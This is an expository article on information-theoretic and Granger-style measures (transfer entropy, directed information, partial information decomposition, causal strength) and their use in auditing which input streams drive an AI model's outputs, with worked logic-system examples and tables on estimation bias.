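# Measuring which inputs drive a model's outputs with transfer entropy, directed information and Granger-style tests

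## What the measures are and what they are asked to show

Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information are statistical measures of how much one series of observations helps to predict another. Their standard definitions come from econometrics (1969), physics (2000) and communication theory (1990), respectively. Researchers now apply them to AI models, which often have several separable sources of input, called input streams. For example, a model might receive a photograph and a typed question and return a short answer. An auditor with logs of all three from ten thousand runs might want to know which stream drives the answer.

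All three measures compare how well the output can be predicted with and without an input stream, and score the stream by the improvement it brings. Much of their appeal is that they are observational, meaning that they need only records of what happened and the auditor changes nothing. In an intervention, by contrast, someone sets an input, such as a photograph, to a chosen or random one, regardless of what it would otherwise have been, and runs the model again. The scores often agree with the results of interventions, but they can also disagree badly, for reasons already visible in the definitions.

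### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete variable Y measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the values Y can take, and the result is the average number of bits an optimal code needs per independent draw. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and a constant has an entropy of 0. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

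Conditional entropy, H(Y | A), is the average uncertainty that remains in Y for someone who knows A. Mutual information is the difference that the knowledge makes:

I(A ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Conditional mutual information is the same difference for someone who already knows a third variable B:

I(A ; Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | A, B)

Suppose a model receives two independent streams, A and B, each delivering a fresh fair bit on every run. The model ignores B and outputs A's bit with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit otherwise. The output Y is then a fair bit, with an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing A reduces the uncertainty about Y to 0.469 bits, so I(A ; Y) is 0.531 bits. Knowing B doesn't reduce it at all, so I(B ; Y) is 0. In this example, the scores correctly identify A as the only input that affects the output.

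Mutual information has no direction, since I(A ; Y) equals I(Y ; A). Delaying one of the two series before comparing them can add a direction, but Schreiber (2000) argued in *Measuring Information Transfer* that this still does not separate information that passes between two systems from information they share through a common history or a common input. The measures below account for the shared history by including the output's own past in the comparison.

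### Granger's test

The British econometrician Clive Granger wanted a definition of causality that economists could test on data. In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969), he credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the idea of judging a cause by whether it improves prediction. Under Granger's definition, one series causes another if the best prediction of the second has a smaller error variance when it uses all the information in the universe than when it uses all that information except the first series. Because no one has all that information, he used a chosen set of series instead and, for practical work, replaced the best predictor with the best linear one.

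The usual measure turns his comparison into a number. Write A⁻, B⁻ and Y⁻ for the past values of the two streams and the output. Fit one regression that predicts the present output from Y⁻ and B⁻, and a second that also uses A⁻. Then

F(A→Y | B) = ln (error variance without A⁻ / error variance with A⁻)

If adding A⁻ halves the error variance, F is ln 2, or 0.693. If it changes nothing, F is 0.

The result of a Granger test depends on which series are included. Granger gave the case of a hidden series that drives X after a delay, while Y is a noisy reading of the same hidden series. If only X and Y are analysed, Y Granger-causes X, although nothing passes from Y to X. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in their memoir *Clive Granger*, note more generally that adding variables to an analysis can reverse its conclusions. They also report that Granger meant the test as a forecasting exercise on new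 data, and was disappointed that people mostly ran it on the data they had used to fit the regressions. This problem affects the auditor too, because adding an input to a least-squares regression never raises the error on the data used for fitting, even when the input is pure noise.

Linear prediction can miss nonlinear dependence. If the output depends on the size of a past input but not its sign, and the input is symmetric around zero, a linear fit shows no relationship, so F is 0 even if the input completely determines the output. Linear prediction also makes little sense for words or labels, which many models output. In *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, Chamberlain (1982) judged linear definitions inadequate for discrete data and replaced them with one based on conditional independence, under which A does not cause Y if Y is independent of A's past, given Y's own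 past.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how far the data depart from that independence. Schreiber defined it for two systems that evolve in time, and in the notation used here it is a conditional mutual information:

T(A→Y) = I(A⁻ ; Yₜ | Y⁻) = H(Yₜ | Y⁻) − H(Yₜ | Y⁻, A⁻)

Here Yₜ is the output at time t, and the analyst chooses how many past steps A⁻ and Y⁻ contain. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in his notebook page *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) that the quantity is an information, not an entropy, but the name is still used.

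Schreiber's simulations show the effect of including the term Y⁻. He simulated a lattice of simple equations in which each site influences only the next one. At one coupling strength, the lattice settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The mutual information between neighbouring sites was then one bit, but the transfer entropy was zero because each site's own past was enough to predict its next state. In a lattice built from a different equation, the mutual information between a site's state and its neighbour's next state was zero, while the transfer entropy was positive in the direction of the coupling and zero in the opposite direction.

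Conditioning on the output's past does not remove a common cause. In recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea, Schreiber found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the other way, over a wide range of measurement scales, and conceded that some external trigger could be acting on both. For a known common driver he suggested adding it to the condition. With the other input stream in that role, the result is conditional transfer entropy:

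T(A→Y | B) = I(A⁻ ; Yₜ | Y⁻, B⁻)

Conditioning can decide whether an analysis finds the right connections. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) gives exact results for Gaussian processes on simple networks. On a directed tree, where influence spreads outward from a root, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning is positive for many pairs of nodes that have no link. Nodes on separate branches share an ancestor, and if its signal reaches one node before another, the first helps to predict the second. In the auditor's case, the ancestor might be the user, who chose the photograph and then wrote a question about it.

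Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the regression measure and the information measure coincide when all the series are jointly Gaussian, apart from a factor of two:

F(A→Y | B) = 2 T(A→Y | B), with T in nats

The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the difference between two such entropies is half the logarithm of the ratio of their variances. Halving the error variance, which gave a Granger value of 0.693, therefore gives a transfer entropy of 0.347 nats, or half a bit.

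Under Gaussian assumptions, ordinary regression is enough to calculate transfer entropy, and the resulting Granger value has a known large-sample distribution that can be used for significance tests. Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy. Outside the Gaussian case, a nonzero Granger value still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can be nonzero when the Granger value is zero, as when an output depends only on the size of its input. Transfer entropy covers such cases but is harder to estimate, since estimates from finite data can be far from the true value even on average (estimation bias).

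### Directed information and the present input

Transfer entropy uses only the source's past. That suits a heart and a pair of lungs, but a model that answers a question as soon as it arrives may depend on the present input and nothing earlier. James Massey, an information theorist who was studying communication channels with feedback, published a measure in 1990 that counts the present input as well. Over n steps it is

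I(Aⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σₜ I(A₁…Aₜ ; Yₜ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁)

Massey was modifying an earlier quantity of Hans Marko's, which, like transfer entropy, stopped at the step before. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, write the relation between the two measures exactly. Each term of Massey's sum is a transfer entropy, computed with the whole past, plus the information that the present input adds about the present output:

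I(A₁…Aₜ ; Yₜ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁) = T(A→Y) + I(Aₜ ; Yₜ | A₁…Aₜ₋₁, Y₁…Yₜ₋₁)

In the copying example, the bits are fresh on each run, so earlier bits don't help predict the present output. If a question and its answer have the same time index in the log, the transfer entropy from A is zero, and the added term supplies all of the directed information, 0.531 bits per step. If the answer is logged one step after the question, the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits. An auditor who computes only transfer entropy from the first kind of log would wrongly conclude that the model ignores A, the only stream it uses.

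Granger met the same problem in economic data. He thought that apparent instantaneous causality often came from infrequent recording, so it might appear in quarterly figures but not in monthly ones. Similarly, it might appear in a log with one line per conversational turn but not in a log with one line per generated token.

The present-input term, however, is symmetric between Aₜ and Yₜ, so it cannot by itself establish which came first. The auditor has to establish the order from outside the data, which is usually easy with an AI model because the software passes it the question before the answer exists. Massey's measure is also a sum of non-negative terms and grows as the log gets longer, so one divides by n to compare logs of different lengths. When a second stream B is present, conditioning works as before, except that B's present value normally belongs in the condition too. Tsur and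 colleagues note one recent proposal to use directed information to quantify how context influences the tokens a language model generates.

### A score belongs to a model and a dataset together

All of these measures need something to vary. Many models are deterministic in use. If the software always picks the most probable token, for example, the same photograph and question give the same answer each time, so all the entropy in the logged answers comes from differences among the logged inputs. If the software instead samples tokens from the model's probabilities, the sampling adds uncertainty that remains even when every input is known, such as the 0.469 bits left over in the copying example.

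If a log contains only one prompt, run ten thousand times, the inputs never vary and every input stream scores zero, however strongly the model depends on it. Granger excluded such cases, writing that his theory is not relevant for nonstochastic variables. Under his definition, a series that can be predicted exactly from its own past has no other cause. With continuous variables, the score can instead grow without limit. Schreiber showed that this happens to transfer entropy as the measurement gets finer, if one series determines another without noise. A finite score between two layers of a deterministic network may therefore depend mainly on how coarsely the analyst binned the values.

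The input distribution also matters in less extreme cases. In the table, the copying model stays the same and only the log changes. Values are in bits per run, and each answer is matched to its own inputs.

| Log | A alone | B alone | A, given B | B, given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are independent fair bits | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| B agrees with A in 90% of runs | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0 |
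| B always equals A | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| A is 1 in 99% of runs, B is independent | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |

For each of these logs, the output is 1 with probability 0.1 when A is set to 0 and 0.9 when A is set to 1, and setting B has no effect. This change in the output's distribution is the interventional effect. It is the same for every log, although A's scores range from 0 to 0.531.

When the streams agree in 90% of runs, B scores 0.320 bits only because it resembles A, even though it has no influence on the output. Conditioning on A reduces B's score to zero, but conditioning on B also reduces A's score to 0.211 bits, which understates A's influence. The two streams together always provide 0.531 bits in this example. One way to divide that total is to count the 0.320 bits that B provides alone and assign only the remaining 0.211 to A. When the streams are identical, each has a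 conditional score of zero, and no calculation on the log can show which one was used. This overlap is called redundancy, which is information that each stream provides on its own. Synergy is information available only from the streams together, and conditioning can raise a score when it is present.

Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, worked out how large the loss is in linear systems. In their simplest case the next value of a receiver x is a·x + c·y plus noise, so c fixes how strongly the source y acts. They define the response as c² times the variance of y, divided by the variance of the noise. This is the size of the receiver's reaction to a typical fluctuation of the source, relative to the noise. They then measure Granger causality as the proportional rise in error variance on dropping y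 (F is the logarithm of one plus this number), and find

Granger value = response × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between source and receiver. The reason is that when the analyst drops y, the regression uses x as a partial substitute for it, and only the part of y that x cannot predict counts as y's contribution. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the response. Conditioning on more variables can only deepen the loss in this setting, since it leaves less of the source unexplained.

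Cattafesta and colleagues also applied the formula to resting brain scans of ten people, divided into 80 regions. The Granger value was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned on the receiving region alone, and 73.0% below it when they conditioned on all the other retained regions. They computed the response from a linear model fitted to the same scans, without stimulating the brains, so the figures compare two measures from one fitted model and do not test either against an experiment. They do show that the Granger value can be far below the response in ordinary data.

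### Three questions

The auditor's question, "Which stream drives the answer?", can mean at least three things. One is which stream predicts the output. Transfer entropy, directed information and Granger-style tests all address this directly, and it is enough for some purposes, such as forecasting which requests a model will refuse.

The measures are also asked to show what would change the output under intervention. Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, defended the Granger measure against the criticism that its values do not follow the sizes of the coefficients in the equations that generate the data. They replied that it is meant to measure "causal effect", by which they mean the reduction in prediction error, not to recover the coefficients. On their account, a source that the receiver's own past fully determines should score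 zero. This seems right as a description of what the measure does, but it is little help to an auditor who wants to know what happens when somebody replaces the photograph, because that depends on the mechanism. Barnett and colleagues had written in 2009 that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

Shalizi's first, harsher reaction was that the measures ignore confounding and the difference between inference and influence, but he adds that a paper by Maxim Raginsky, which ties directed information to causal graphs, shakes his confidence in that view. Tsur and colleagues present Raginsky's result along with a simple example of confounding, in which a variable Z determines both X and Y. X predicts Y perfectly in the observed data, but setting X by hand does not change Y. For two series with no outside common cause, they show that the average gap between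 observing the whole input series and setting it equals the directed information from past outputs to later inputs. The gap is zero if the outputs do not influence later inputs.

Software can record everything an AI model reads, so the hidden common causes that trouble economists and neuroscientists need not arise. The remaining problem is that the recorded streams depend on one another, and the table shows how much this dependence alone can affect the measures.

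The remaining meaning concerns how well each input stream predicts the correct answers in the task's data. Suppose most questions about bananas in a dataset ask for their colour, and the correct answer is nearly always "yellow". The question then predicts the correct answer well without the photograph. This is a property of the dataset, so it holds whether a model uses every pixel or ignores its input altogether. An analyst who trains a new predictor of the correct answers from each stream measures this property. To learn about the model, the analyst has to use the model's own outputs as the target. For the copying model, if the streams are independent and the correct answer is always B's bit, B provides 1 bit of information about the correct answer and 0 bits about the output.

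### Three levels of access

How far the auditor can get with these questions depends on what access the auditor has. With logs only, prediction is within reach, subject to estimation error. Interventional effects are sometimes within reach as well. If the log contains every stream that affects the output, and changing A would not itself have changed B, a standard adjustment formula that Tsur and colleagues derive from Raginsky's result applies:

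P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, B = b) P(b)

The sum runs over the values b of the other stream, and do(A = a) means that someone set A to the value a. The formula requires records of every combination of a and b it uses. If B agrees with A in 90% of runs, the other 10% provide the mismatched pairs, and the true effect can be recovered from a long enough log. If B always equals A, there are no mismatched pairs, and more data of the same kind will not help. Photographs paired with questions written about them fall between these cases, probably closer to the second.

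Querying the model removes that obstacle. The auditor can shuffle the photographs among the questions, run the model on the new pairs, and see whether the answers change with the photographs. Repeating one pair many times shows how much of the variation comes from random sampling, and if the interface returns answer probabilities, the auditor need not estimate them by counting. The auditor must still choose which inputs to try. Shuffling may pair a question about the colour of a banana with a photograph of a bridge, and the model's behaviour on such pairs may be a poor guide to how it behaves on the pairs users send.

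Developers have access to a model's internals, as does anyone when the model's weights are published. With this access, an auditor can record the numbers that pass between layers and overwrite them during a run. The auditor can then keep the photograph and the question the same and replace only what one layer passes on about the photograph. This tests whether the information reached the answer by that route, which is a narrower claim than swapping the photograph tests.

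## Small logic systems in which the true influence is known

When a system consists of a few bits and a known rule, an analyst can calculate every score exactly and work out by hand what an intervention would do. If a score still misleads, the cause is the measure or how the analyst reads it, since nothing was estimated from data. Five such systems show the main ways this happens. In each, the output is one bit that depends on the inputs at the previous step. The inputs are fair coin flips unless the rule sets them differently.

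### Inputs that matter only in combination

The exclusive-or of two bits, written ⊕, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, built a critique of transfer entropy on this operation. In their first example, the output combines the last input with its own last value:

Yₜ = Aₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁

The output's past alone does not help predict its next value, because the input, a fresh coin flip at each step, determines whether the output changes. The input's past alone does not help either, because a separate coin flip set the output's starting value. Together, the two pasts determine the next output exactly, so the transfer entropy from A to Y is 1 bit, the whole uncertainty of the output.

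James and colleagues call this an overestimate. They define information flow as information in the output whose cause lies solely in the input's past. Here, the analyst would attribute the bit to whichever source they considered second, A or Y's past. Because the bit comes from both together, James and colleagues think it is wrong to assign it to A.

Intervening on the input shows that the 1-bit score correctly indicates influence. Holding the input at 1 makes the output flip at every step, while holding it at 0 freezes the output. But the score doesn't imply that the input has the same effect every time, since an input of 1 turns the output on if it was off and off if it was on.

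The second example replaces the output's memory with another input:

Yₜ = Aₜ₋₁ ⊕ Bₜ₋₁

Now the transfer entropy from both A and B is 0, while the conditional transfer entropy from each is 1 bit. An auditor who scored the streams one at a time would conclude that the output is unrelated to either. A network diagram that links pairs of related series would show three unconnected points, which is why James and colleagues recommend hypergraphs, where one link can join three or more points.

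An experiment that compares only overall output frequencies also misses the effect. With B random, half the outputs are 1 whether A is set to 0 or 1. Comparing runs with the same B reveals the effect. Similarly, swapping the photographs given to a model could change every answer but leave the overall share of "yes" answers unchanged, so the auditor has to compare answers question by question.

### Inputs that duplicate one another

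In the third system, the output copies A. The model never reads the other stream, B, which is a copy of A with a random 20% of its bits flipped. Without conditioning, B still scores 0.278 bits because it resembles A. Conditioned on the other stream, A scores 0.722 bits and B scores 0. Setting A determines the output and setting B has no effect, so conditioning again identifies the right stream but understates its influence.

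If B is an exact copy of A, both conditional scores are 0, as in the earlier table, and the rule can't be recovered from the data either. Ay and Polani show this in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006, final version 2008) by comparing two rules. Under one, the output always copies A. Under the other, it copies A when the streams agree and is a coin flip when they disagree. Since the streams never disagree in the data, both rules produce the same records, and the only way to tell them apart is to set the streams to different values.

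### An input that the output's past already predicts

Next, suppose A alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and the output copies it one step later. The output also alternates, so its own past predicts it and the transfer entropy from A is 0, as in Schreiber's repeating lattice. Yet A fully determines the output, and if A were held at 1, the output would stay at 1.

In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) discuss a similar system, which they credit to Ay and Polani, where two series copy each other's last value. They point out that directed information also fails on this system, because it too conditions on the output's entire past. They concede that the example is "somewhat unfair" because no amount of observation can distinguish it from two series that never interact and each invert their own last value.

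So they add noise, which does leave traces of the rule in the data. If each copy goes wrong with probability ε, and H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, then

T(A→Y) = H(2ε(1 − ε)) − H(ε)

The transfer entropy is 0.211 bits with 10% errors and 0.060 bits with 1% errors. It falls even though the input controls the output more tightly, because at the lower error rate the output's own earlier value predicts the output almost as well as the input does. The mutual information between the input and the output it produces rises from 0.531 to 0.919 bits. Janzing and colleagues find a similar pattern in a linear version with Gaussian noise. As the noise shrinks, the transfer entropy approaches half a bit, while the mutual information between input and output grows without limit.

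### An input that never varies

The last system is a one-bit version of the log with a single prompt. The output again copies A, but A is 1 in every record, so every score is 0. Setting A to 0 would still change every output. An instruction that a developer places before every prompt is also constant, so logs alone cannot show its effect.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition gives names to what the conditional scores mix together. As Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) recount in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced it in 2010 to separate repeated from complementary information, a distinction that mutual information does not make. It splits what two sources tell about a target into the redundancy R and synergy S described earlier, and unique parts U_A and U_B, each of which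 only one source gives:

I(A ; Y) = R + U_A

I(B ; Y) = R + U_B

I(A, B ; Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

Subtracting the second line from the third gives the conditional score:

I(A ; Y | B) = U_A + S

Conditioning on B thus removes the redundancy but adds the synergy. In transfer entropy, B is the output's own past, so transfer entropy equals the unique information from the input plus the synergy between the input and that past. In the exclusive-or with memory, transfer entropy consists entirely of synergy.

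For the five systems, these equations determine every part, as long as no part is negative. When neither source predicts anything alone, R and both unique parts must be 0, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. For the alternating input, the whole bit is redundant between the input's past and the output's past. In the system with 20% flips, 0.278 bits are redundant and 0.722 are unique to A.

In other systems, the three equations are not enough to determine the four unknowns. Suppose the output reports both of two independent fair bits. Each input alone gives 1 bit and the two together give 2. The equations then allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit, with an equal amount of synergy. Williams and Beer's original definition gives a redundancy of 1 bit, although the inputs' independence suggests 0. Each input's conditional score is 1 bit in either case, but the equations do not determine how that bit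 divides into unique and synergistic parts.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to defining the parts and find no consensus. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no definition can keep three familiar properties of mutual information at once: no part is negative, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and information follows a chain rule, by which the information about a pair of targets equals the information about one plus the information about the other once the first is known. A reported figure for synergy therefore means little unless the definition used is also stated.

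Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, reanalyzed the recordings of heart rate and breathing from Schreiber's sleeping patient. They found unique transfer consistent with zero in both directions, and concluded that the transfer entropy came from the combined state of the two signals. But they used their original definition of redundancy, which finds a full bit of redundancy between independent inputs in the example above. Overstating redundancy understates unique information, so the result is weaker evidence against unique transfer than it appears. They also found, independently of that definition, that heart rate gave the most information about the next breath when chest volume was low, somewhat less when it was high, and very little in between.

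The critics of transfer entropy later proposed a way to isolate the part they consider flow. In *Modes of Information Flow* (2018, revised 2026), James, Masante Ayala and colleagues borrow the idea of a secret key from cryptography. They define intrinsic flow as the information shared by the input's past and the present output that an eavesdropper who knows the output's past could not reconstruct. In practice they calculate an upper bound, the smallest conditional mutual information that can be obtained by randomly garbling the output's past. Using daily rises and falls from 2000 to 2008, they found significant intrinsic flow from the S&P 500 share index to 80 of 252 member stocks, and from none of the stocks to the index.

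They still advise analysts to use transfer entropy to test whether flow is present, because the intrinsic measure gives more false positives, and to use the intrinsic measure only for the flow's strength. The intrinsic measure also comes no closer to matching the effect of an intervention. It can never exceed the transfer entropy or the plain score of the input alone, so it is 0 for both the exclusive-or with memory and the alternating input, although setting the input changes the output in each.

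### Measures built on intervention

Ay and Polani measure information flow by taking the formula for conditional mutual information and replacing the observed probabilities with those that hold under intervention. They start from how hydrologists trace water, which is to add a dye that the river does not already contain. The equivalent for information would be to add randomness unrelated to anything in the system and see where it turns up. But information does not add up as water does, so the added noise would not directly reveal the flow in the undisturbed system. Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*, make the connection between transfer entropy and information flow explicit by writing them as one quantity computed from two different distributions.

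When B does not influence A, we can measure the information flow from A, with B imposed, by drawing values of A and B independently, each with its usual frequency, setting both, and recording the output Y. The flow is I(A ; Y | B) over these runs. For the two rules that were indistinguishable when A and B were exact duplicates, the flow from A is 1 bit if the output always copies A, and 0.311 bits if a coin flip decides the output whenever A and B disagree.

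If B influences A, the formula draws A from its distribution after B is set. Janzing and colleagues object that when A is a perfect copy of B, setting B also fixes A, so the flow from A with B imposed is 0 however strongly the output depends on A. They think the strength of an influence should depend on how the output responds to its inputs and on how often the inputs take each combination of values, but not on how the inputs came to be related.

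Their alternative, causal strength, treats the influence of A on Y as a wire. They cut the wire and feed the open end with independent values that have the same frequencies as A, then measure how far the resulting distribution departs from the original:

C(A→Y) = Σ p(a, b, y) log₂ [ p(y | a, b) / Σ p(y | a′, b) p(a′) ]

The outer sum runs over all combinations in the intact system, and the inner one over the replacement values a′.

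The alternating input is 0 on half the steps and 1 on the other half. In the intact system, input and output are either both 0 or both 1, with probability 1/2 each. After the cut, the output copies an unrelated fair bit, so all four combinations have probability 1/4. Each combination that occurs in the intact system is therefore twice as likely there as after the cut, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. This makes the causal strength 1 bit, while the transfer entropy is 0. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) describes this as a correction for series whose own past predicts them well but does not cause them.

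Janzing and colleagues also prove that their measure, causal strength, equals the conditional score I(A ; Y | B) plus a correction that is never negative and is zero when A and B are independent. In the system with 20% flips, the conditional score is 0.722 bits and the correction is 0.278 bits, which add up to 1 bit. With an exact copy, the conditional score is 0 and the correction is 1 bit.

The table compares the measures in bits. The "other source" is the output's own past for the exclusive-or with memory and the alternating input, and the other stream in all other cases.

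| Input | Score alone | Score given the other source | Causal strength | Does setting it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exclusive-or with memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A or B, exclusive-or of two inputs | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A, copied by the output | 1 | 0.722 | 1 | Yes |
| B, A with 20% of bits flipped | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A, when B is an exact copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B, an exact copy of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
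| A, alternating | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A, constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Cutting the wire is easy to do as an experiment. Janzing and colleagues give the example of redistributing a vaccine at random, so that the same share of patients receive it as before, regardless of who asked for it. An auditor can make the same cut by shuffling photographs among questions. Calculating the formula requires knowing how the output responds to combinations of inputs that may never have occurred, so logs alone may not be enough, as Janzing and colleagues acknowledge.

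Causal strength also fails to detect the influence of a constant input, because feeding a wire the constant it already carried changes nothing. Channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies could produce, would be 1 bit here. Janzing and colleagues considered capacity but preferred to measure the influence of changes that actually occur, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. This is less of a problem when one can run the model on any input, and an auditor worried about unusual inputs may want to know the capacity.

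The causal strengths of individual inputs need not add up to their joint strength. In the exclusive-or of two inputs, each input has a strength of 1 bit, and so do both together. The sum can also be too small, as when the output is the majority of three identical copies of a bit. Cutting any one wire has no effect, because the other two copies still form a majority, so each strength is 0, but cutting all three gives 1 bit. A model that receives the same fact in its image, its question and its chat history might behave like this, and testing one stream at a time would then show no effect for any of them.

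Information flow lacks a chain rule, so it does not divide neatly among inputs. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) proposes a measure that has a chain rule and meets Janzing and colleagues' requirements, though the paper focuses on networks with several inputs and one output.

### When transfer entropy supports a causal reading

In all of these systems, transfer entropy correctly measures how much an input helps predict the output. A forecaster who knows the output's past gains nothing from also watching the alternating input, so the score of 0 is correct. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and reject only its interpretation as a flow from one place to another.

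Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that prediction and causal effect are separate and that both should be measured. They compared transfer entropy with Ay and Polani's information flow in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under the rule they chose, rule 54, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it.

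When conditioned on the last 16 states of each cell, transfer entropy was almost zero in the background and high at the gliders. Information flow was about equally strong in both. Like the alternating input, each background cell is predictable from its own past, but the pattern persists only because the cells act on one another, and changing a neighbour would break it. Lizier and Prokopenko regard both results as correct. Transfer entropy detects the gliders, which researchers have long described as carrying information across the automaton, while information flow reflects the rule that operates everywhere.

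They then found settings under which transfer entropy and information flow nearly coincide. Averaged over the automaton, the information flow from a cell's left neighbour was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour was 0.193 bits with 16 of the cell's past states, but 0.521 bits with only one. A cell's next state depends directly on its last state but not on any earlier one, so conditioning on the earlier states removed influence that was already reflected in the cell's history.

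The main requirement for a causal reading is therefore to condition on everything else that acts directly on the output, including the output's own past only to the extent that it does so. In the alternating-input example, the output has no memory, so its past should be left out. The score is then 1 bit, which matches the causal strength. For an AI model, the way the software builds each input often determines whether to include earlier answers. If each question goes to the model without any record of earlier answers, those answers cannot affect the next one. In a chat, the earlier answers are part of the input, so the analyst should condition on them.

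Leaving out a real cause can make an input seem to have influence when it has none. Lizier and Prokopenko measured transfer entropy from a cell two positions away from the output, too far to influence it in a single step. The score was positive when they left out the other neighbours, and fell to zero when they conditioned on the cells that do act on the output.

The adjustment formula given earlier accounts for common causes only if the back-door criterion is met. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) expresses this criterion in terms of conditional directed information. The input must not affect the conditioning variables, and those variables must block every path by which something else could influence both the input and the output. The size of the conditional score also equals the causal strength if the input is independent of the output's other causes.

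The formula needs records of every relevant combination, and this requirement is the hardest to get around with logs alone. In Lizier and Prokopenko's example, a short circuit starts a house fire only if flammable material is nearby, but an overturned oil stove could also start one. If the records never include a short circuit near flammable material without the stove or some other trigger, transfer entropy cannot show that short circuits cause fires.

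## Estimating transfer entropy from counts and nearest neighbours

The scores in the logic systems came from known rules. An auditor with a log has to estimate scores from data, which introduces errors. Suppose a log contains a binary input and a binary output whose values are all independent fair coin flips. The true transfer entropy is 0, but an estimate from counts is almost always positive.

### Why counting gives a positive score

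The standard, or plug-in, estimate replaces the probabilities in the definition with observed frequencies. With 1,000 steps of binary data and one step of history for each series, each combination of last input and last output occurs about 250 times. After an output of 0, the next output might be 1 in 131 of 250 cases when the last input was 1, and in 119 of 250 cases when it was 0. Chance easily produces a gap of this size, but the estimate counts it as information. If the gap is similar after an output of 1, the estimate is 0.0017 bits. A gap in the other direction would raise the estimate just as much, so the errors do not cancel when estimates from many logs are averaged.

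Their average size follows from the bias in entropy estimates. An entropy calculated from frequencies is too low on average, because the frequencies fit the sample better than the true probabilities do. With M possible values and N observations, the shortfall is about (M − 1)/(2N) nats. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) traces this result to early work by Miller, Basharin and Harris. A conditional entropy is an average over conditioning states, weighted by how often each occurs. Rarer states have larger shortfalls but proportionally smaller weights, so each state contributes about (M − 1)/(2N) to the total shortfall.

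Transfer entropy is the output's entropy given its own past, minus its entropy given both pasts. Because there are more combinations of both pasts, the subtracted entropy is too low by more, and the difference is too high by about

bias ≈ (S − 1)(M − 1)C / (2N ln 2) bits

Here S is the number of states of the input's past, M the number of output values, and C the number of conditioning states. If the condition contains only the output's past, C is the number of states of that past. Adding another binary stream to the condition doubles C.

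For the coin flips with one step of history, S, M and C are all 2, and the bias at N = 1,000 is 0.0014 bits. With five steps of each history, S and C are both 32, and the formula gives a bias of 0.72 bits for an output whose entire entropy is 1 bit. The approximation is already failing here, because the two pasts have 1,024 possible combinations but there are only 1,000 steps, and any combination that occurs only once appears to predict the next output perfectly.

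The table compares the formula with a direct calculation of the average estimate for coin flips. All scores are in bits. The last column shows the score that only 5% of unrelated logs should exceed, according to a chi-squared test.

| Steps of each history | N | Bias formula | Average estimate | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0043 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
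| 5 | 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 0.0077 |

The test comes from *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett and Bossomaier, 2012), which shows that the plug-in estimate compares how well two models fit the data. One model predicts the output from both pasts, and the other uses only the output's past. If there is no link and the log is long enough, 2N times the estimate in nats follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters in the larger model, (S − 1)(M − 1)C, which is 2 for the coin flips with one step of history and 992 with five. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, which gives the bias formula again. *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) develops similar theory for the plug-in estimate of directed information.

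Even N = 10,000 is not long enough with five steps. The bias formula is only 7% too low, but the average estimate has reached the threshold, so the test would report a link in about half of all unrelated logs instead of 5%. *JIDT* (Lizier, 2014), which describes a widely used software toolkit for these measures, adds that discrete data approach the chi-squared distribution much more slowly when some values are far more common than others, and words are an extreme case.

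Words also have too many possible values for estimating transfer entropy from counts. With 1,000 possible inputs, 1,000 possible outputs and a single step of history, the test has about a billion degrees of freedom. Reducing the bias to 0.01 bits would take about 72 billion steps of data.

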